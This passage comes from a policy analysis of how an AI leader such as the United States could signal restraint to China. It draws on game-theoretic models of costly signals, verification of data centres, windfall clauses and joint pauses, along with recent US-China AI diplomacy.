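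Outside assessors offer a way round this, because they can see secrets and publish only their conclusions. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. METR told readers that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. A rival therefore learns whether something important is missing without learning what it is.

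METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers read five passages omitted from the public version, saw a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence. The review took up Anthropic staff time and gave slightly more people access to the company's secrets. Anthropic could end the arrangement, but the reviewers would still know what they had learned.

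Disclosure to a hostile state is much riskier. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that the monitoring needed to prove compliance can also expose a country to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned weapons also learns how to strike it.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, an agreement without inspections can hold if

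[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is what the cheater gains from its new weapons compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of arming. If λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, then τ must be at least one third to deter cheating. If spies and satellites provide only 0.2, inspections could raise τ above the threshold, but the monitoring state might also learn from them how to win a war with few losses, which would give it a reason to break the agreement itself.

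Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three rivalries that account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War even though it had no banned weapons left to hide, because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to watch Germany. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which each navy could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

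Satellites can find the large data centres that train AI, which in this respect are more like battleships than biological laboratories. A rival would therefore learn little about where the biggest sites are from an official list of them. The rival could learn more if the list showed which site held the most advanced models, or included military sites that the rival had missed.

Giving a rival better targets could undo the reassurance that disclosure provides. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, a visible slowdown lowered the rival's estimated chance of being trampled from about 22 to 18 percent, just enough to make it hold back. But if the same openness helped the rival choose targets and raised the attack's chance of success from 50 to 60 percent, its expected gain from attacking would return to its original level. Gan's estimates of the cost of monitoring include only resources,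 so they omit this danger.

The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes a seminar at which Vaynman applied the same argument to newer technologies. AI complicates the argument because one data centre can be used for hospitals, research and military planning. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. An inspector therefore has to learn what a data centre's chips are doing, which exposes far more than counting them would.

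### Promises about power and profit

A leader can also make promises about what it will do if it wins. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their AI to behave. The United States has already pledged such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. An AI trained on such a specification would be less likely to help the US government destroy another state.

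The modest version of this idea is a paragraph in a public document. It does not reduce the developer's lead or reveal anything, and the developer can quickly delete it. Patell and Guest think it would still send some signal, and a stronger one if the government made the paragraph harder to remove.

The ambitious version is an AI that would refuse to help with such an attack whoever gave the order. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee because it puts the option permanently out of reach. It would also be extremely hard to build:

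- Users often get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo some of its training.
- An AI that refused to design weapons might still invent something that engineers could turn into one. Closing that gap would mean restricting a lot of ordinary science.
- The AI would have to pass the same restriction on to every successor that it helped to build, which could make it harder for people to correct its goals if they turned out to be wrong.

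As the promise becomes more binding, the United States goes from giving up almost nothing to giving up an enormous amount, and almost all of the added loss is in options the promise rules out. The wording matters too, since a broad clause could stop the United States from using AI for a cyberattack in defence of an ally. Some critics complain that such promises are a gift to adversaries, but Patell and Guest reply that the United States would benefit from a lower risk of preventive war. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the ability to win.

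A windfall clause is the pledge from the race models to donate part of any enormous profits, which lets the leader afford more safety. Bova and colleagues show how the clause changes the leader's own payoff. Let τ now stand for the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and *d* for how much less the winner values a donated dollar than one it keeps. A winner with safety *s* used to expect a payoff of *s*. Under the clause it expects

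(1 − τ*d*) × *s*.

In a winner-take-all race without a clause, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and expects a payoff of 0.2. If firms value donations 40 percent less than profits (*d* = 0.4), the smallest pledge that brings complete safety is (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4 × 0.2), or 87 percent. The leader's payoff is then 1 − 0.87 × 0.4, or 0.65. The leader gives away most of the prize but more than triples its expected payoff, because the prize is no longer likely to be lost in a disaster. With a lead of 0.2, the leader gains from making this smallest pledge as long as *d* is below 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83 percent.

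Bova and colleagues also find that firms generally gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous, and seldom want to leave once they learn who is ahead. A firm that signs the pledge doesn't give up its lead or its secrets, and if it thinks a windfall is unlikely, it gives up very little expected revenue. The main cost is the profit it would owe if it did win a windfall. The main doubt is whether anyone could collect that money, since a company that had won a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

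Between governments, promising to share the gains from AI works only for gains that can be divided. The United States could promise China medicines, cheap access to AI or a share of tax revenue, but it couldn't share military superiority without giving it up.

### Preparing to verify and to slow down

Some steps make a later slowdown possible without slowing anything now. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of IFP's report, set five tests for such measures:

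1. They should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. They should be cheap or clearly useful even if the feared risks never appear.
4. They should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. They should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

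The fourth test directly addresses the objection to unilateral restraint. The second test conflicts with the safety share in Gan's model, which protects the leader's pace by taking computing power from customers. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, IFP would instead move computing power from that research to customers or safety work. That would preserve more of AI's immediate benefits but shrink the lead. A government can't fully protect customers, the lead and the safety budget at once, because all three depend on the same chips.

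IFP's 23 recommendations also include measures that China wouldn't regard as concessions, such as tighter export controls and more spying on Chinese AI developers. IFP estimates that, in the best case, policy could extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. A longer lead would give the United States more room for concessions, but Chinese experts who already see American calls for a slowdown as containment would find plenty of support for that view in IFP's recommendations.

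The clearest bargain on it is technology for verifying how others use their chips. IFP says that barely 50 people in the world work on this, by an optimistic count. The methods under study try to answer one question while revealing as little else as possible:

- Meters in a data centre could infer from power use whether its chips were training a model or serving customers.
- Inspectors could rerun a small random sample of the work and check that it matched what the operator had declared, without seeing sensitive data.
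- An AI that both sides trusted could read confidential records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

None of these methods is mature yet, but they would greatly ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe if they worked. IFP proposes building a fully verifiable data centre and paying prizes to teams that cheat on mock agreements without getting caught, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses before a rival does. It also wants the government's testing centre, CAISI, which would help lead this work, to get at least $84 million a year, less than 0.4 percent of what Alexander expected GPT-6 to cost.

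Preparing to verify AI agreements mostly adds options. IFP warns that without better verification, pacing AI "could become a euphemism for pausing it", because governments could check an agreement only by inspecting intrusively or shutting down data centres. Waiting also makes verification harder. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so dangerous training runs will eventually fit into clusters too small to monitor. Barnett recommends tracking chips now and keeping them in large data centres, where smaller users could rent them remotely.

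These preparations also carry a risk, because a system that shows a government what every large data centre is doing could help that government or a favoured company control everyone else's AI. The fifth test addresses this danger. Technical limits on what inspectors can learn would reduce it, so the features that protect a country's secrets from its rival would also give its own citizens some protection.

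The table compares the proposals. The figures for lead come from the estimates above and depend on their assumptions.

| Proposal | Lead lost | Main cost | Can the leader undo it? | What a rival could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the safety share to 25% at customers' expense | None, or about 18 days with 10% fewer chips | Services and revenue | Yes, quickly | Little, because safety and capability research look alike |
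| Current safety rules | 3 to 6 days | Delay and staff time | Yes, by changing the law | Published policies and some test results |
| Sharing safety methods | About 0.6 months for each 10% rise in diffusion | Secrets | No | The methods, but not how widely the leader uses them |
| Listing data centres | None directly | Secrets that could help an attacker | No, except for new sites | The sites, which satellites can check |
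| Updates on AI capabilities | Little if they omit methods | Secrets | Only by ending future updates | The claims, but not the models behind them |
| Outside assessors | Almost none | Staff time and possible leaks | Yes, by ending access | The assessor's conclusions and a note of important redactions |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | None for a written principle | Closed options, if the promise is binding | Yes for the text, no for a true guarantee | The text, but not whether the AI obeys it |
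| Windfall clause | None directly | Future profits | With difficulty, if courts can enforce it | The contract |
| Preparing to verify and slow down | Almost none | Money and the risk of misuse | Yes | The technology, if the leader publishes or shares it |

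## Whether a rival would believe a cheap concession

A leader can publish a safety policy or list its data centres and keep almost all of its lead. But a leader that planned to dominate its rival could do the same, so the rival would learn little from either step. A long pause would be much more convincing, but the leader might lose the race by pausing.

### Who pays for the step

Suppose the rival can't tell whether the leader is trustworthy and would keep to mutual restraint, or is an exploiter and would use the rival's restraint to pull ahead. In arbitrary units, a trustworthy leader gains 5 if the rival believes it and holds back too, and an exploiter gains 3 from being trusted. If a concession sets the leader back 4, only a trustworthy leader would make it, because it would end up 1 better off, while an exploiter would end up 1 worse off. If the concession sets the leader back only 2,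 both kinds of leader would make it, so the rival couldn't use it to tell them apart.

Now suppose that AI offers a decisive lead, which raises the exploiter's gain to 12. The exploiter will take any step that means giving up less than 12, and the trustworthy leader will refuse any that means giving up more than 5. No step that requires the same sacrifice from both can prove that a leader is trustworthy. A step that required a sacrifice of 8 would attract only exploiters, so a rival would be making a serious mistake if it took a large sacrifice as proof of good faith.

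The leader therefore needs a step that costs an exploiter more than it costs a trustworthy side, and inspection can do this. Say that inspections cost either kind of leader 1 in staff time and leaked secrets, and catch an exploiter's hidden work with probability *q*. An exploiter that gets caught loses its chance at the 12 and suffers a further loss *L*, perhaps because the rival starts racing harder. It refuses inspection if

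(1 − *q*) × 12 − *qL* < 1, or *q* > 11/(12 + *L*).

Inspectors need a 50 percent chance of catching a dishonest leader if *L* is 10, and a 92 percent chance if *L* is zero. The honest leader is 4 better off in both cases, provided the inspectors don't accuse it falsely. So an honest leader can make a concession that gives up little and is still good evidence, as long as a dishonest leader would lose a lot by making it.

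### Kydd's account of reassurance

The standard theory of such signals in international relations comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains Kydd's model as a two-round game. In each round, two states choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows its own type but not the other's. The second-round payoffs are as follows.

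| Outcome for a state | If it is trustworthy | If it is an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake. Each state thinks the other is trustworthy with probability *t*, the level of trust.

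The best outcome for the trustworthy is that only they cooperate in the first round, so that they can recognise each other and cooperate in the second. Working through the payoffs gives the conditions for this. By cooperating in the first round, an exploiter gives up α on average, and in return it can expect to gain 2*t* by cheating a trusting partner in the second. It won't bother to pretend if α is above 2*t*. A trustworthy state gives up only α(1 − 2*t*), because it doesn't want to cheat anyway, and it also expects to gain 2*t* later. If trust is below one half, cooperation therefore separates the two types when

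2*t* < α < 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

The upper limit is always higher than the lower one, so some first step works at every level of trust above zero. Kydd concludes that states that want only security can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", though more mistrustful states have to start with a smaller step. This is close to Osgood's advice, except that a first step can also be too small. Below 2*t*, exploiters start to make the same concession, so it no longer distinguishes them from states that want only security.

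Kydd's conclusion depends on the exploiter's later prize staying in proportion to the other payoffs. If a decisive lead raises that prize from 2 to *X*, the exploiter pretends unless α is above *Xt*. No first step works unless *X* is below 2/(1 − 2*t*).

| Trust | First-round stakes that separate the types when the prize is 2 | Prize above which no first step works |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 to 0.25 | 2.5 |
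| 20% | 0.40 to 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 33% | 0.67 to 2.00 | 6.0 |

At 10 percent trust, the leader has to choose the size of its first step almost exactly right, and if the prize is only a quarter larger than Kydd's, no size works. The objection to unilateral restraint assumes that AI races involve low trust and a large prize, so Kydd's optimism doesn't automatically apply to them. It applies much better if a lead in AI would be valuable but not decisive.

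Kydd's main historical case is Gorbachev. In Kydd's account, Gorbachev's attempts to improve relations succeeded only once he made sacrifices such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. The withdrawals fit the rule from the worked example, since an aggressive Soviet Union would have wanted to keep those positions and so would have lost more by leaving than a peaceful one.

### When the prize is dominance

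Patell and Guest study the hardest version of the problem. In their model, the United States is on its way to a decisive advantage, and a rival that fears destruction must decide whether to attack first. A restrained United States gains nothing from destroying the rival, while an aggressive one gains *V*. A preventive war reduces each side's payoff by *c*.

If *c* is 5 and *V* is 7, a restrained United States would give up as much as 5 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 12, because peace also gives it time to reach dominance. These figures come from the unfavourable version of the worked example. The favourable version can't occur in this model, because both types want to avoid the war and the aggressive type always has an extra reason to.

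Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek to compare four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the signaller pays | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | No |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Losing its reputation | Yes, if the loss is at least *V* |
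| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Leaving assets with a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least *V* |

Sunk and installment costs fail to reassure a rival because they don't change a state's later choice about whether to attack. An aggressive state can accept them, wait and then attack. This weakens the idea that a leader could prove its good intentions simply by sacrificing something large.

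Unlike Kydd's signals, tied hands and deposits usually don't reveal which type of state the rival faces, because both types take the step. The rival can hold back anyway, because even an aggressive United States would lose by attacking. In the unusual case where the aggressive type would rather fight at once than leave a decisive advantage unused, a large enough penalty can also reveal the type.

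Damage to reputation is unlikely to be a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and a dominant country would have less reason to care what other governments thought. Congress could constrain a president more by requiring consultation before any first strike, but it would have to word the requirement carefully. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so similar wording might not cover a strike by AI-designed weapons, which might involve no troops and end in a day.

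Patell and Guest also suggest stricter reporting to Congress on secret weapons programmes derived from AI. They acknowledge that this could backfire, because a rival might infer from the new rule that the United States expects to have such weapons soon.

A deposit looks more promising for a leader that wants to keep its lead. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and keep using them remotely. If it attacked its rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. As long as the United States kept its promise not to attack, it would lose little computing power, although storing chips abroad could make its models easier to steal.

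The size of the deposit is a harder problem, because a sum that is enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. An aggressive United States might also try to take the chips back by force, though it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

### Removing the option to attack

A guarantee that made an attack impossible would remove the need to decide how large a penalty has to be. Besides AI systems that refuse to help destroy another state, Patell and Guest consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. A rival would have to trust that nobody could remove the restriction or make the weapon register a false attack, and that such weapons made up most of the American arsenal. Each side would also have a reason to propose conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler limit, such as making missiles disable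 themselves on entering the rival's airspace, would be easier to agree on because a missile would only have to detect its own location.

Another possibility is an automatic penalty that locks or destroys important American assets, such as military data centres, after a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions returned after a party reported a serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But sanctions can be reversed after a false alarm, unlike the destruction of a data centre.

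All these guarantees are hard to verify. The rival would need to confirm that the systems it knows about have the promised limits and that no others exist. Inspectors could make some progress by examining the known systems, but ruling out hidden ones would probably require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. Patell and Guest do not expect the United States to accept such schemes soon, and think it far from obvious that it should.

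### Shifting power and changing intentions

Two further problems affect almost any promise about what a country will do with powerful AI. Patell and Guest call one the power shift problem. The rival sees how the United States behaves while other countries can still resist it, but has to predict how it would behave once they can't. A long record of restraint under the present balance of power is only weak evidence about that.

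The type shift problem is that intentions change. A new president may want different things, and even the same officials may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Suppose the rival is convinced that the United States is restrained today but sees a probability *p* that it will turn aggressive. If being destroyed would cost the rival *V*ᵣ, it holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*ᵣ.

If the rival loses 5 in a war and 50 if it is destroyed, it attacks once *p* passes 10 percent. A country that elects a president every four years would struggle to keep *p* below that, because the next president might not honor the concession.

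Patell and Guest apply this problem to tied hands as well, but it seems less serious there. A penalty larger than *V* would still deter a country that had turned aggressive, unless the country had come to value dominance more than it feared the penalty. Changing intentions most weaken steps that work by revealing what a government wants now. This favours inspections that continue for years, because they give the rival new evidence after every change of government.

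These results apply to a rival that is sure a decisive advantage is coming. A real government would probably be much less sure, so the leader would only have to reduce its fear enough that attacking no longer looks worthwhile. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, so a promise might need to hold for only a few years. Under these conditions, imperfect signals can be enough, and even diplomacy helps a little. Private assurances are easy to give insincerely, but officials who repeat the same aims for years provide some evidence that they mean them.

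### What happened in the laboratory

In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, Lindskold (1979) tested GRIT directly by having 96 people, half of them women, play a repeated game against a simulated opponent. In the first ten trials, the opponent cooperated half the time. In the next block, it either continued this way or switched to GRIT, which meant announcing conciliatory moves, making them and sometimes retaliating if the player exploited them. In the last block, it always cooperated in both conditions.

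People cooperated more with the GRIT opponent whether they chose before it, after it or at the same time. The difference persisted in the last block, when they could exploit the opponent without retaliation. The result for people who chose second is the most relevant to AI, because they could see the opponent's concession and take advantage of it. Without GRIT, those who chose second cooperated less than the others.

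The design doesn't show whether the announcements or the conciliatory moves produced the effect. Another experiment inspired by Osgood varied how strongly the opponent retaliated before it turned conciliatory. Equal retaliation brought more cooperation at first than some other levels, but the advantage faded, and an opponent that hadn't retaliated at all did not do significantly worse. These results only slightly support Osgood's rule of answering exploitation in kind.

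Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. The computer paired players at random and assigned each one payoffs that made them either trustworthy or an exploiter. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy. That chance was one third, one half or two thirds. The second round paid up to $1, and first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of that to twice as much.

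The direction of the results supported Kydd. When first-round stakes were lowest, fewer than 60 percent of the players who cooperated were trustworthy, compared with almost 85 percent when stakes were highest. Since about half of all players should have been trustworthy, cooperating at the lowest stakes was only weak evidence of trustworthiness, and cooperating at the highest stakes was much stronger evidence. But trustworthy players became less willing to cooperate as the stakes rose, so pairs of them were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were intermediate.

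Cooperation was disappointingly low. Across all levels of trust, pairs of trustworthy players cooperated in the second round just over 40 percent of the time at the best stakes. With high trust, they cooperated at most 54 percent of the time, although the model predicted 100 percent. With low trust, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

Many players earned less because they were too suspicious. In one high-trust condition, players who cooperated in the first round earned an average of $0.91, while those who defected earned $0.65. When cooperation was the better choice, trustworthy players who defected were later right about their partner's type 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated.

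Governments may calculate more carefully than students, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge, and they also have far more to lose. Players who misplaced their trust lost a dollar or two at most and soon met another partner. In Lindskold's game, an exploited opponent could try again on the next trial, but a leader that loses a decisive lead in an AI race cannot. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people interpret concessions than about how often a government would risk making one.

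People also interpret the same concession differently. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 Iran deal. Costly signals mostly changed the minds of people who needed reassurance least, so they divided opinion. If officials react the same way, an American concession on AI would make the most difference to those in Beijing who already favoured cooperation. It could still matter if those officials were competing for influence with more suspicious colleagues.

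### Can many small steps persuade?

Repetition can make a weak signal strong. Suppose the rival starts 20 percent confident that the leader is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy leader is 1.5 times as likely as an exploiter to take each small step. Four steps would raise the rival's confidence to 56 percent, and seven to 81 percent.

This calculation treats every step as a new test, but an exploiter that has decided to behave well until it gains a decisive lead will take the seventh step as readily as the first, so the rival should learn almost nothing from the later ones. A series of steps persuades the rival only if continuing becomes harder for an exploiter, because the stakes grow or the steps expose more of what it would need to hide. Osgood's advice to spread steps over different fields may help. An exploiter could easily publish one safety policy after another, but it would struggle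 to hide a project from inspectors, visiting scientists and people counting its chips all at once.

The foreign policy scholar Carla Freeman applies the idea to the United States and China in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (2025). In her account, each country begins with unilateral steps that are easy to take at home and fit its existing policies, then moves on to harder ones as the other responds. For example, the United States could make its surveillance flights near China more routine and predictable, and China could show that it will use military hotlines in a crisis. Freeman says the stronger side usually moves first.

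Steps that fit a government's existing policies are easy to begin, which also makes them weak evidence of good intentions. Freeman mainly counts political burdens at home, which differ from the burdens that matter to Kydd. Freeman rates joining talks on military AI as easy for China, but considers an agreement on it difficult for the United States, because it would depart from years of policy and expose the president to the charge of being soft on Xi Jinping. An American agreement would therefore probably give Beijing stronger evidence of good intentions than a Chinese offer to talk would give Washington. Even so, a president who hoped to dominate China might consider the criticism worth accepting.

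The steps that give up little may be more useful as preparation. Routine contact between the two militaries would give them a way to arrange inspections that could prove either side trustworthy, though the contact itself would not prove this. Freeman warns that conditions are less favourable than in the Cold War, when the superpowers had reached rough parity, had been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis and were both worried about China.

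### Weakness or propaganda

A rival that notices a concession may misread it. If the rival decides that the leader is slowing down out of fear or lack of money, it has a reason to push harder.

Horowitz described a form of unilateral arms limitation that guards against this, in which a country announces how it will respond if a rival takes advantage. An AI leader could do this by publishing the conditions under which it would return to full speed.

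A rival may also dismiss the step as propaganda, as some Chinese experts did when they took American calls for a slowdown as an attempt at containment. They were reacting to proposals that would also have bound China, so their suspicion doesn't show how Beijing would respond if American companies slowed down and asked for nothing specific in return.

Small steps between China and the United States sometimes signal better relations. Freeman notes that China has tried to reopen military dialogues when it wanted to improve ties. But it also cuts such contacts to show displeasure, and in 2024 it cancelled arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A dispute unrelated to AI could likewise undo the effect of a concession on AI. Freeman adds that President Trump's record of changing course quickly may make Beijing reluctant to invest in diplomacy, which is an example of the type shift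 problem.

Beijing may not even know who is making the concession. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. A Chinese official who thinks this way might see one company's pause as American restraint, or as a trick if its competitors carried on. A leader that wants a reply would do well to find out beforehand what Chinese officials would accept as evidence, much as Kennedy's staff sounded out Moscow before his speech in 1963.

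## Whether an answer could come in time

Each round of GRIT takes time because even a rival that believes a concession is real has to check it and choose a reply. In 1963 and 1991, the replies came within days or weeks. The United States and China have usually taken longer to reply on AI.

### The American and Chinese record

The closest the United States and China have come to a GRIT exchange on AI concerned nuclear weapons. In October 2022 the United States promised to keep humans involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar promises, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

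China therefore took about two years to match a unilateral American promise. The leaders had agreed a year before Lima to start talks on AI, and officials had met in Geneva in May 2024. This was also an easy case, because neither country had an obvious reason to let a machine launch its missiles, the promise slowed nobody's research, and the statement didn't provide for verification.

Diplomacy moved faster in 2026. In September, Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time. At a summit in Washington on September 25, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and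 agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

The summit produced no binding agreement on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". On November 19 the leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). They also agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed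 to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Both leaders now accept some guardrails in principle, but neither summit is known to have limited how fast either country develops AI. There is also little sign that either government has answered a unilateral slowdown by the other. Companies made the American pauses of 2026, and the two governments negotiated the summit agreements. Washington tightened its limits on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, but the meeting still went ahead, so an unfriendly step does not necessarily end the talks.

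### How many rounds fit

In Gan's takeoff model, a leader at full speed covers the first half of the capability index in about 15 months and the second half in about three. The table shows how many complete rounds would fit into each period if each took as long as past exchanges did.

| Exchange | Time taken | Rounds in the first 15 months | Rounds in the last three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush's initiative to Gorbachev's reply, 1991 | 8 days | 57 | 11 |
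| Kennedy's speech to the test ban treaty, 1963 | 45 days | 10 | 2 |
| Washington summit to Shenzhen summit, 2026 | 55 days | 8 | 1 |
| Agreement to hold AI talks to the nuclear statement, 2023–24 | 12 months | 1 | 0 |
| American nuclear promise to the joint statement, 2022–24 | 25 months | 0 | 0 |

The 2026 figure understates how long a round would take, because neither government had to carry out a concession and let the other verify it between the two summits. The delay also matters more late in the takeoff. While waiting 55 days for a reply, the leader would move through about 6 percent of the capability index in the first half and about 30 percent in the second. By the time the reply arrived, the original concession might no longer be the right size.

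Governments could save time by agreeing in advance on what each would do when its AI passed a particular test. The new incident channel could deliver a message in minutes, though checking a concession would still take longer. Companies can respond faster than governments. Four American labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, though endorsing a slower pace is much easier than actually slowing down.

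### A game about pausing together

If rounds take too long, the two countries could agree to pause together while they work out the next step. In Gan's model, neither country gains on the other during a joint pause, so it can last longer than the 12 months a leader could pause alone. A 36-month joint pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 2.3 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes its takeoff. If the danger lasts until both finish, a 24-month joint pause still leaves the risk at 79 percent.

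But either country might advance in secret. Gan models this as a game in which surviving is worth 1 to each country and controlling advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries split control equally if they make the same choice, and a country that advances alone gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs are calculated the same way, with the leader's listed first.

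| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance. With monitoring, a country that catches the other in time can restart its own programme and get 1.0 instead of 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheater in time with probability *q*, cheating doesn't pay when

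2.5 ≥ 3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q*, or *q* ≥ 32%.

The chance of being caught in time, *q*, depends on the response window, *w*, which is the time left to answer a secret advance. Gan sets the leader's window equal to the follower's catch-up time minus any delay in restarting. If monitoring detects a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, then *q* = 1 − e^(−*mw*), and a *q* of 32 percent requires an *mw* of at least 0.383.

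Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m* in the base case. Pausing together instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Together, the two limits require a response window of at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months.

### Why the window shrinks

At the start of a joint pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and closes the gap faster.

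| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed, in findings per month | Each country's payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Their preference switches at month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. An observer who looked only at the two countries' best models would see no change. If the follower stopped adding chips when the pause began, its catch-up time would be longer than 12 months and would not shrink.

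The date moves a long way when the terms or the assumptions change.

| Change from the base case | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring at double the cost | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
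| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| Leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | Month 10.8 |
| Diffusion supplies 61 percent of the follower's progress instead of 81 | Month 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 percent | Month 2.5 |

Matched safety research helps by making the joint pause safer, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. Gan assumes that it lowers the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent. In the base case, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation by almost 13 months, about twice as much as matched safety research does. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation could hold until too little of the 36-month pause is left for a cheater to catch up before it ends. A leader can also work on lowering the cost alone, by paying for research on verification and opening its own data centres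 to tests.

The last two rows matter most for the United States and China, because China's share of computing power probably puts it between the two rows. The agreement would then hold for two and a half to eight months. Two countries with equal capability and computing power could sustain it until month 12.4 if a cheater needed a 12-month lead to win, but not at all if a six-month lead were enough.

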